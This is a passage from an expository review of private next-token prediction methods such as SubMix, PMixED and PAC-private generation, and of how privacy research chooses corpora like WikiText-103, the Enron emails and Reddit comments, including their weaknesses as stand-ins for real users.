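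In its policy on biographies of living persons, Wikipedia tells editors to write conservatively, respect the subject's privacy, and immediately remove contentious claims that lack a good source. An article may still mention someone's illness, but usually because a published source reported it first.

A copy of an article can do harm by preserving an error after the original is corrected. In May 2005, an unregistered editor posted a hoax biography on Wikipedia that described the journalist John Seigenthaler as a suspect in the assassinations of John F. and Robert F. Kennedy, and it stayed up until September. A corpus copied during those months would have kept the accusation, and a model trained on it could have repeated the claim long after Wikipedia removed it. WikiText-103 is less likely to contain such an error because it draws on Good and Featured articles, which go through review, but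 it still preserves them as they stood in 2016.

Wikipedia's editors face a different risk. The site's public edit history lists each change with the editor's account name or, for many older edits made without an account, an IP address. Someone could use it to study an editor's interests or working hours. WikiText-103 contains only the articles' titles and text, so a model cannot learn from it who wrote what.

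A model that reproduces WikiText-103 therefore reveals almost nothing new about anyone. Even membership inference is harmless, because anyone can download the corpus and see which articles are in it. Researchers could use the edit histories to link articles to their authors, but each article would then belong to many editors, just as an email belongs to its sender and all its recipients. The methods below use simpler substitutes for people.

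### Synthetic users in SubMix

In *SUBMIX*, Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) describe a user's data as everything that person wrote, such as all their non-public social media posts. For their experiments, they cut WikiText-103 into blocks of 512 tokens and treat each block as the complete writings of one synthetic user, which makes roughly 200,000 users. An average article has about 3,600 tokens, so its text is divided among about seven users.

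SubMix is a form of private prediction. A company using it fine-tunes its models without noise, keeps them secret and limits what their answers reveal about the training data. This avoids the drawbacks of DP-SGD, but every answer uses up part of a privacy budget, whereas a model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of questions under the same guarantee.

SubMix assumes that a prediction is safe to release if models trained on different people's text agree on it. The first three steps below are training, and the other four produce each token:

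1. Divide the users at random into k parts.
2. Split each part into two halves, keeping all of a user's text in the same half.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of a public model on each half.
4. For each part, mix the predictions of its two models with the public model's prediction. Give the fine-tuned models the largest weight at which the two mixtures differ by no more than a target β.
5. Average the weights of all the parts, average the predictions of all the fine-tuned models, and mix the result with the public prediction using the average weight.
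6. For each part, calculate how much this final mixture would change without it, and deduct the amount from that part's budget.
7. If every part still has some budget left, draw the next token from the mixture. Otherwise use only the public model from then on.

Ginart and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by their Rényi divergence, usually of order 2:

D(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(y)² / Q(y), with y running over the vocabulary

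This is zero if the distributions are identical and grows quickly if P gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under Q.

Suppose Ruth's company uses eight parts, and someone asks for the next word after "Ruth's treatment starts on". The public model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.20, and so do 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models. The remaining model, which was trained on Ruth's email, gives it 0.90. For simplicity, this example treats all other words as one alternative. With a budget of 2 for 1,024 tokens, β is about 0.002, and the weight for Ruth's part drops to 0.025. The other seven parts keep a weight of 1, so the average weight is 0.88. The final probability of "Monday" is 0.24, and the answer uses about 0.009 of the budget for Ruth's part. After about 217 such answers, that budget would run out and only the public model would respond.

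If the fact instead appeared in many people's emails, so that both halves of every part contained it, all 16 models might give "Monday" a probability of 0.90. SubMix would then use that prediction unchanged and deduct nothing, because removing any one part would make no difference. It treats widely shared information as general knowledge, even if it is about one person.

### What SubMix achieved

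On WikiText-103, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5 before fine-tuning and 20.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. With a budget of 2 for 1,024 tokens, SubMix had a perplexity of 26.9. It therefore kept this share of the improvement:

(37.5 − 26.9) / (37.5 − 20.0) = 61%

Ginart and colleagues put the share at nearly 75% in their introduction but do not explain the calculation. They may have divided 20.0 by 26.9, which gives 74%. But by that measure the public model would score 53% without any fine-tuning, so 61% is the better figure.

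The budget of 2 is also an order-2 Rényi guarantee, and converting it to an ordinary ε adds ln(1/δ), which is 11.5 when δ is 10⁻⁵. The resulting ε of 13.5 allows a likelihood ratio of about 740,000. When SubMix stops using the private models can also reveal something about the data. One correction in the paper's appendix adds 9.2 to the privacy loss, with a perplexity of at most 27.8.

Even this guarantee covers the removal of a whole part, not of one user. Without Ruth's emails, her part would still have two models, but one would make different predictions. Comparing the two cases therefore takes two changes, removing her part and then adding it back without her emails. Ginart and colleagues give a rule for converting the guarantee for a part into one for a user, but it requires a Rényi order above 2, so it does not apply to their main result.

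Splitting articles into synthetic users creates a further problem. With eight parts, the seven blocks of an average article end up in about five of them. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that many of the models contain blocks from the same article, which they say reduces the benefit of averaging the models' predictions. This overlap also affects privacy, because removing one part leaves most of the article in the others. A user-level guarantee has to cover related texts together, but here the blocks of one article are treated as belonging to separate users.

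Ginart and colleagues also tested SubMix on more than 200,000 patents, treating each whole patent as a user. SubMix again improved considerably on the public model, so its benefit does not depend on splitting documents. But an inventor can have several patents, so this test does not show how well SubMix protects everything one person wrote.

In a separate attack, each artificial user had a single sentence containing a random code of two to five digits. The ordinary fine-tuned model reproduced a real code in at least 90% of attempts. SubMix prevented the attack even with a privacy budget of 100, which gives almost no formal guarantee. Each code belonged to only one user, so nothing in the other users' text would lead the models to agree on it. The test did not include a secret that several people had written about, which would be harder for SubMix to protect.

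### PMixED and AdaPMixED

SubMix can run out of budget before it has answered all the questions. Flemings and colleagues' method, PMixED, avoids this by fixing the number of tokens in advance and giving each an equal share of the budget. They divided WikiText-103 into 80 separate subsets and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on each. For every token, PMixED does the following:

1. Select each of the 80 models with a probability of 3%.
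2. Mix each selected model's prediction with the public one, so that the mixture stays within a fixed distance of the public prediction.
3. Average the mixtures and draw the next token from the result.

About 9% of the time, step 1 selects no models and the public model alone supplies the token. The random selection strengthens the formal guarantee, as random batches do in DP-SGD.

With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for 1,024 tokens, PMixED had a perplexity of 32.0, compared with 38.6 for the public model and 25.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. It kept 49% of fine-tuning's improvement over the public model. Its perplexity was about 1 lower than that of DP-SGD at the same ε, although the two guarantees cover different units.

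In PMixED, neighbouring datasets differ in one whole subset, and Flemings and colleagues let the developer decide how to divide the corpus. If a company kept all of Ruth's emails in one subset, the method could protect her as a user. The guarantee for her would be much weaker if the company spread her emails across many subsets.

Flemings and colleagues say that this guarantee is stronger than protecting a single record, because each record is only a small part of a subset. That does not follow, for the same reason as with SubMix. Removing a record changes the subset's model but does not delete that model, and the new predictions could differ from the old ones by more than either differs from the public model's. Ginart and colleagues more carefully say that neither kind of guarantee is always stronger.

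When total privacy loss is capped, a longer output allows less loss per token, so PMixED has to stay closer to the public model. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduces a follow-up, AdaPMixED, that calculates each token's actual privacy loss. It removes each subset's model from the calculation in turn, measures how much the prediction changes, and counts the largest change as the token's privacy loss. It also adds a noisy test that uses the public model alone when the private and public predictions are too far apart.

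AdaPMixED generated predictions for 99,840 tokens with ε = 5.25 and a perplexity of 30.0. DP-SGD had a perplexity of 32.5 at ε = 8. In a smaller experiment with 9,728 predictions, PMixED had an ε of 4.40. Calculating the actual privacy loss reduced it to 0.96, and adding the noisy test reduced it only slightly more, to 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore came from measuring the loss more precisely.

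An ε of 5.25 calculated this way is not directly comparable with an ε of 8 for DP-SGD. The first value depends on the private text and on the questions people ask, so the company cannot know it in advance. Publishing it can also reveal something about the text, and Flemings and colleagues say a company would need to protect the value before releasing it. The ε of DP-SGD does not have this problem, and it covers any number of later answers.

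### PAC-private generation

A method from September 2026 uses a different kind of guarantee. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, treat a whole WikiText-103 article as one record. They use 2,048 articles and add 16 canaries. Their method works as follows:

1. Make 128 random selections of the records, so that each record appears in exactly 64 of them.
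2. Fine-tune a version of GPT-2 on each selection, and secretly choose one selection at random as the real one.
3. For each token, take the public model's 200 most likely candidates, and find which of them each of the 128 models would choose.
4. Add noise to the real model's choice, with more noise if the models' choices differ more, and release the candidate with the highest score.

If all 128 models choose the same token, that token reveals nothing about which selection is real, so the method adds no noise. This happened at 83% of positions when each model chose its most likely candidate.

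The guarantee limits mutual information, the average amount that the output reveals about which selection is real. The unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin flip is worth 0.69 nats. With a budget of b nats per generated token, T tokens can reveal at most bT. For an attacker who wants to know whether the real selection includes a particular article, the chance of being right is then at most

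1/2 + √(bT/2)

With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, this limit is 51.08%, barely better than guessing.

At that budget, the method predicted 42.4% of tokens correctly, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model fine-tuned on all the articles. It kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The noise lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the loss came from training each model on about half of the articles.

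Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their method with PMixED, setting both so that an attacker could guess membership correctly at most 73% of the time. Their method kept 98% of the improvement its models achieved without noise, for outputs of 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. However, the small corpus limited PMixED to 32 subsets, compared with 80 in its original test. PMixED also has to satisfy differential privacy for any dataset, while the newer method's guarantee depends on the random selection in step 1.

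That dependence matters for a person whose text is in the corpus, because the guarantee hides only which selection is real and assumes that the attacker already knows every record and all 128 models. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this by forcing the 64 models whose selections contained a canary to choose its secret token. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, the output revealed no measurable information about whether the real selection contained the canary, but the secret token still appeared about half the time in either case.

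If the secret were Ruth's diagnosis, a reader would therefore see it in about half of the answers. Differential privacy would compare the system with one that had never used her record. Here, half of the selections always include her record, and the models for those selections affect which tokens are available even when another selection is the real one. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani state that their guarantee does not prevent the model from repeating private content.

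Repetition makes this worse. Suppose ten of Ruth's emails mention her diagnosis and each is a separate record. A given selection has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing none of the ten, so the chance that all 128 selections contain at least one is about 88%. If the models all learn the diagnosis and agree on it, the method releases it without noise. Treating all her emails as one record would prevent this if nobody else wrote about her illness.

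### Generated tokens and training tokens

All four methods track the privacy loss for each token they generate. This is easy to confuse with treating each training token as a record. The table shows how much text the guarantees cover.

| Method | What the guarantee hides | Tokens generated | Reported privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubMix | One part of the corpus, made up of many synthetic users | 1,024 | 2, as an order-2 Rényi divergence |
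| PMixED | One of 80 subsets, each with about 1.3 million tokens | 1,024 | ε = 8 |
| AdaPMixED | One subset | 99,840 | ε = 5.25 |
| PAC-private generation | Which random selection of articles is real | 1,000,000 | 0.00023 nats |

PMixED uses an average ε of less than 0.01 for each token it generates. This ε limits what a generated token reveals about a whole subset of the training data, not about a single training token, and the privacy losses add up as the output gets longer.

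With an ε of 1 per training word, Ruth's 77-word email has a total ε of 77, even if nobody ever uses the model. If the company instead uses private prediction, treats all of Ruth's emails as one record and allows an ε of 0.01 per generated token, her total ε grows with how much other people use the model, regardless of how much she wrote. After 500 generated tokens, it is 5.

### From articles to people

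WikiText-103 is good enough for testing whether a method's privacy accounting is efficient, how much computation the method needs and how quickly its predictions get worse as the output grows. If two methods use the same articles, the same model and comparable guarantees, the one with better predictions has a real advantage on that kind of text.

The results are much weaker evidence of how well a method would work on a company's email. SubMix's synthetic users all have 512 tokens, while real senders differ greatly in how much they write. A prolific sender would fill far more of one part of the data than a quiet one, so the two models for that part could differ much more. SubMix would then rely more on the public model, and its predictions would probably get worse.

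But keeping each person's emails together could also help. Ginart and colleagues found that averaging several models improved predictions less on WikiText-103 than on the patents, and they attribute this to articles being split across models. With real users, the models would have less text in common, so averaging them might help more. A test on Wikipedia blocks cannot show which effect would be larger for email.

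## How research corpora are chosen and justified

Ruth's company would want to know how well private training works on email before using it on its own staff's messages. Researchers have to find that out on other people's text, and an ideal corpus for the purpose would meet six conditions:

- Each text has a label that links it to the person who wrote it.
- The texts contain the kind of thing people want to protect.
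- Researchers may lawfully share the corpus, so that others can repeat the test.
- It covers enough people for user-level noise to average out.
- The base model did not see it in pre-training.
- Earlier researchers used it, so new results are comparable with old ones.

None of the corpora in common use meets all six, mainly because text private enough to be a good test can rarely be shared. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) explains that European data protection law and similar rules forbid passing personal data to third parties without a legal ground, such as the informed consent of the people concerned. Getting consent to share a company's email could mean asking everyone mentioned in the messages, including people who can't be contacted.

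Properly anonymized text falls outside these rules, but anonymization requires much more than deleting names. Pilán and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. Text without such details is safe to share but a poor test of whether a model leaks them. Pilán and colleagues instead built their benchmark from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe real people's lives in detail. In these texts the person at risk is the subject, not the author, so a guarantee for each author would not protect that person.

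The need for results that can be compared across studies also conflicts with the need for a corpus that models haven't seen in pre-training. If anyone can download a corpus, AI companies that collect text from the web probably will too.

### The Enron emails

The most widely used email corpus exists because of a fraud investigation into the energy company Enron. McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026) recount the corpus's history in *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*. After Enron went bankrupt, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated the company and released about 1.5 million emails that its employees had sent or received. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology acquired the collection, and a curated version of about 500,000 emails became public. Its curators later removed some messages at employees' request. Carnegie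 Mellon University distributes the current version, which dates from 2015.

The employees wrote these emails for particular readers and did not expect the public to see them, which makes the corpus useful for privacy research. Chua and colleagues call it a suitable approximation of real user-level applications because real people wrote the emails on many subjects and may have included personal details. Mitchell and colleagues still chose it in 2026 as a rare public dataset that was originally sensitive, though they list their reliance on it as a limitation.

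Researchers disagree about whether it is right to use the Enron emails at all. McKechnie and colleagues paid members of the public to read some of them and judge their relevance to search queries. An earlier team had rejected this because it conflicted with the aim of protecting sensitive information. McKechnie and colleagues reply that the emails have been public for over a decade and that former employees have had time to request removals. This defence is weaker for people who never worked at Enron. One email that McKechnie and colleagues print as an example of sensitive content is about a couple outside the company whose son has diabetes, and the family may never have heard of the corpus.

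Removals may also bias the research. People were most likely to request the removal of the emails that troubled them most, so the remaining emails may make a company's email seem less sensitive than it is.

The Avocado corpus, which contains the emails of a defunct technology company, is an alternative. McKechnie and colleagues report that it costs about $1,500 and that its licence forbids sharing the documents, which rules out studies like theirs. Those terms protect the people in the emails better, but make it harder for other researchers to check a result.

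The Enron corpus is also limited because all the mail comes from one firm's accounts and is roughly 25 years old. The number of people in it depends on how researchers filter it. Kandpal and colleagues had 136 senders with at least 28 emails each, while Chua and colleagues had about 18,000, at least half of whom had no more than two records. A test of user-level privacy on Enron therefore has either very few people or many people who wrote almost nothing, and neither version resembles a company with thousands of regular email users.

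### Reddit and Stack Overflow

Forum posts are much easier to obtain, and every post has an account name attached. Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020), in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, used 10,000 Reddit comments as their private training data. They admit that the comments are "not truly private" but chose them because they were written by individuals and probably contain personal information. This argument about the text's content is reasonable and more candid than most.

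However, Kerrigan and colleagues' privacy accounting assumed that nobody had contributed more than one comment. They say that if one person contributed up to γ records, ε should be divided by γ, but by group privacy it should be multiplied by γ, and δ grows as well. Their main private model had an ε of 9.75. For someone with ten comments, their rule would give an ε of 0.975 when the correct figure is 97.5, so the people who wrote the most would appear to have the best protection.

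In *Differentially Private Set Union*, Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues (2020) protected everything one user contributed. They wanted to collect common words and phrases from private text for uses such as suggesting replies to email, and they tested their method on Reddit data. Reddit is suitable for testing the per-user accounting because it has many users with different amounts of text. It is less useful for estimating how many useful phrases the method would find in email, where people write to a few colleagues about shared business.

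Researchers often get Reddit comments from Pushshift, an archive that outside developers built by copying public posts. Kandpal and colleagues used it and kept 5,194 accounts with at least 100 comments each, which excluded people who comment only occasionally. Commenters knew that anyone could read their comments, but nobody asked them whether researchers could train models on them. An archive can also preserve a comment after its author deletes it. In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access and began charging for large-scale use of Reddit data. Researchers with older copies can still use them, but newcomers may struggle to get the same comments and repeat an experiment.

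Stack Overflow comes closer to having its users' permission, because they publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence that lets others copy the text if they credit the author. But the licence only covers copyright, and someone who accepted it years ago to help other programmers did not necessarily agree to let a model learn their habits. In 2024 the company also began asking people who download its archive to agree not to train large language models on it.

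The version of Stack Overflow that Charles and colleagues used has 342,477 users, easily enough for user-level training. Its weakness is that most posts are about code and were meant for strangers to read. A good result on Stack Overflow shows that a method can handle many users with very unequal amounts of text, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work on messages like Ruth's.

### News sites, book summaries and benchmark text

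CC-News, a collection of news articles, has no user labels. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this and treat each web domain as a user, because articles from one domain form a distinct group. They wanted corpora that differed in subject, in the meaning of "user" and in the amount of text per user, and CC-News adds variety in all three. Its domains contain between 30 and 24,480 articles each.

A website is a poor substitute for a person as the unit of privacy. Protecting a whole site covers everything a staff reporter writes there, and everything their colleagues write too. A freelancer who writes for five sites has text in five units, so an ε of 1 per site becomes 5 for that person. Someone in the news has even weaker protection, because dozens of sites may report the same fact about them.

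Chua and colleagues justify their use of BookSum, a collection of book summaries, on copyright grounds. Training on copyrighted books without permission can create legal problems, and they suggest that differential privacy could make a model less likely to reproduce the original text. Because the dataset lacks authors' names, they treat each book as the privacy unit. This suits copyright because it limits what the model can learn from all the summaries of one book together. It does not amount to protection for a person, because one author may have written several books.

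BookSum is also very small for this purpose. Its training set has 9,600 records, with an average of 52.2 per book, so it covers only about 184 books. The table compares BookSum with Enron in the setting where Chua and colleagues sampled ten records at random per unit.

| Corpus | Perplexity at ε = 1 | Perplexity at ε = 8 | Perplexity without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 35.2 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
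| BookSum | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |

Weakening the privacy guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 8 made little difference on BookSum, so the dataset is not much help in choosing between methods or privacy levels. Its results alone could suggest that strong privacy barely reduces performance.

Other researchers choose a corpus for reasons unrelated to privacy. Flemings and colleagues tested PMixED on WikiText-103 and One Billion Word, a benchmark from 2013. They considered the two complementary because WikiText-103 tests long-range connections in a text and One Billion Word mostly short-range ones. That is a good reason when comparing language models, but neither corpus shows what happens when one person's facts recur across many texts, which is when the choice of unit matters most.

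Like Flemings and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues preferred public data so that their research could not leak anything private. This ethical argument is sound, but it leads researchers to study the text that least needs protection.

### How private the text is

Whether a corpus is public is a poor guide to how personal it is. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) combined about 200,000 English texts, 20,000 from each of ten user-written sources. A large language model, Mistral Large 3, rated every text from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The table shows the share that scored at least 3, or "somewhat private".

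| Source | Share rated at least somewhat private |
|---|---|
| Mental health forum ("Mental Health Blog") | 77.4% |
| Reddit posts on mental health | 64.7% |
| Reddit confessions | 60.6% |
| Reddit requests for legal advice | 60.3% |
| Medical questions | 44.6% |
| Enron emails | 33.5% |
| Personal blogs | 23.5% |
| Trustpilot reviews | 5.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 2.6% |
| Twitter posts | 1.7% |

By this measure, the public posts on the mental health forum are more than twice as likely to be private as the Enron emails, which were never meant for publication. The results support Kerrigan and colleagues' choice of Reddit, but only for some of its forums. All three Reddit sources in the table come from forums where people discuss their problems, so a random sample of Reddit comments would probably score lower. If a researcher reports only that an experiment used "Reddit", readers lack much of the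 information they need to judge it.

The ratings agree fairly well with human opinion. On a separate set of 250 texts rated by people, the model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.716, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between pairs of people was lower, at 0.54. But the scores measure how private a text seems, not how easily someone could identify its author. Loiseau and colleagues also trained a smaller model to give the same ratings. When they blacked out a random 30% of the words in court cases, it rated the cases as more private, although deleting words cannot reveal anything new. The redaction marks may have made the text look secret.

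Each text is also scored separately. Ruth's forum posts about her job, the size of her company and the start of her treatment might each score 2 or 3, even if together they identify her. The ten-source corpus is useful for choosing text with realistic content, but a test of user-level privacy would also need many texts by each person.

### Text that the model has already seen

Private fine-tuning does not erase what the base model learned in pre-training, so it gives little protection to text that appears in both datasets. Experiments on such text can also make a method look better than it is, because the model may predict familiar text well even if the noise added for privacy prevents it from learning anything new.

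Kandpal and colleagues had trouble finding text with user labels that was not already in the Pile, the collection used to pre-train their models. They argue that the overlap was a tiny part of the Pile and, if anything, weakened their attack. In a test of a defence, however, overlap would make the results look too good.

One remedy for overlap with pre-training data is to use text that few people can access. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) includes medical datasets that researchers must sign an agreement to obtain, and uses a mostly open model so that its developers can check for overlap. *InvisibleInk* (2025) relies mainly on hospital discharge notes from the MIMIC-IV collection, whose terms forbid using them to pre-train language models. It adds Yelp reviews as an example of heavy overlap. Hospital notes are also much closer to what people want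 protected. However, fewer researchers can repeat the work, and a legal ban makes overlap unlikely but does not prove that there is none.

Another remedy is to use text that is newer than the model. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) uses some texts from August 2023, two months after the release of its pre-training corpus, and reports that a search found no overlaps. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-J 6B and articles written after 2020, too late to be in that model's pre-training data. The study also needed text with facts that could be checked, which ruled out most social media posts, the kind of personal writing that private training is supposed to protect.

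The training data of a model built in 2026 may well include articles from 2021, so a test based on them would no longer be valid for that model. *ContinuousBench* (2026) addresses this with an automated pipeline that builds a new corpus and matching questions for each release. It also requires researchers to test the base model without any training on the corpus. If the base model answers 58% of the questions and the privately trained one answers 60%, private training has contributed only two percentage points. The questions concern facts that appear in hundreds of separate records, which a private model should be able to learn without revealing much about any one record.

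It is unclear how much overlap has distorted published results. *SynBench* (2025) compares several datasets using OLMo 2 1B, a model whose training data are public. At ε = 2, classifiers trained on synthetic versions of the two most contaminated datasets did barely better than always guessing the most common label. A biomedical text dataset kept more of its usefulness than any other. Overlap therefore did not explain which datasets did well, but the datasets also differed in size, number of labels and difficulty, so overlap may still have helped.

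### Objections to public pre-training

Removing exact copies does not remove similar data. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) criticize the common practice of pre-training on web data without differential privacy and then fine-tuning with it, though they accept that the results are impressive. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the best private model without pre-training reached 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model first trained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

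Tramèr and colleagues question whether such tests involve any private learning. All ten categories in CIFAR-10, another popular image benchmark, also occur in ImageNet. A model trained on ImageNet can already recognize cats, so private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 mostly teaches it to recognize them in blurrier pictures. CLIP, a model trained on image and text pairs from the web, classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any fine-tuning. Since it used none of the supposedly private images, its ε was 0. Tramèr and colleagues see the same problem in language research, where both the public and the private text usually come from the web.

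A company's email may or may not resemble public text. If it does, a pre-trained model will need to learn little from it, and private training should work well. If it is full of unfamiliar terms and habits, the model has to learn them despite the noise that private training adds. Tramèr and colleagues say nobody can know which case is typical without testing on data that resemble real private text, and they recommend medical records, user reviews and email. They cite the Enron email corpus, which now appears in pre-training collections such as the Pile, so following their advice can bring back the overlap with pre-training data that they wanted to avoid.

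Later work partly answers this objection. Thaker and Wu (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, studied three tasks with very different public and private data. The pre-trained model alone was almost useless on the private task, and so was a model trained privately from scratch. Combining public pre-training with private training improved accuracy by up to 67% over private training from scratch. They explain that public data can teach the model a small set of useful features even if the data contain no answers to the private task. Private training then only has to learn how to combine those features, which takes less data.

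In an updated version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues also point to a study in which private fine-tuning worked nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning on medical images such as chest X-rays. They note that the study did not include a model trained from scratch, so it is hard to say how much pre-training helped.

Kerrigan and colleagues offered early support for public pre-training of language models, but their results were weak. A small network trained on the Brown corpus, a public collection of English texts, had a perplexity of 1,585 on Reddit comments. Private fine-tuning lowered this to 1,473 and ordinary fine-tuning to 1,038, so private fine-tuning achieved about a fifth of the improvement. GPT-2 reached 45 after ordinary fine-tuning. Pre-training did help, since they could not train a usable private model on the Reddit comments alone, but even the pre-trained model could not write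 a coherent sentence.

None of this answers Tramèr and colleagues' main objection, that public web pages also contain private information. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. When a man called Peter W. types his name, the model outputs his phone number. The company can truthfully reply that the number came from the pre-training data, where it had no protection. The company is hypothetical, but GPT-2 had memorized the number, which Peter had once posted with some technical documents. The model had also trained on a leaked transcript of a private online chat.

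Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do harm by spreading information far beyond where someone posted it, and that calling such a model private may undermine trust in differential privacy elsewhere, such as in a census. They suggest pre-training only on carefully curated sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. VaultGemma's developers applied differential privacy to the pre-training data as well, which considerably reduced the model's quality.

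Consent is most practical on a small scale. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) analyses a case in which a few people agree to share their data without protection and everyone else's data stay private. It shows that pre-training on these few examples can greatly improve private training for one specially constructed task, but it does not show that the same is true for email.

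Email also makes consent less meaningful, because Owen could volunteer his message about Ruth's cancer without asking her. Tramèr and colleagues add that people who agree to share data "to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see it, but not the model's other users.

Tramèr and colleagues' last objection is that the largest pre-trained models do not fit on a phone or laptop. Users must therefore send their text to a company's servers, which may expose their private information even if the model protects its training data. They note that developers have since put much more effort into small models that run on people's own devices, which makes this objection less general than it was in 2022.

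### The main corpora compared

| Corpus | Unit | Stated reason or main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, as used by Chua and colleagues | Sender | Real people's email, with personal details | One firm, old mail, and few people who wrote much |
| Reddit comments, as used by Kerrigan and colleagues | Comment | The type of text one might want to protect | Already public, and the accounting assumes one comment per person |
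| Stack Overflow posts, as used by Charles and colleagues | Account | Hundreds of thousands of labelled users | Mostly public posts about code |
| CC-News articles, as used by Kandpal and colleagues | Website | A different kind of text and of "user" | A website is not a person |
| BookSum summaries, as used by Chua and colleagues | Book | Copyright | About 184 books, and no authors' names |
| WikiText-103 and One Billion Word, as used by Flemings and colleagues | One of 80 subsets | Long-range and short-range connections in text | Already public, with no link between texts and people |
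| Ten user-written sources, as used by Loiseau and colleagues | Single text | A wide range of subjects and sensitivity | Ratings ignore what a person's texts reveal together |
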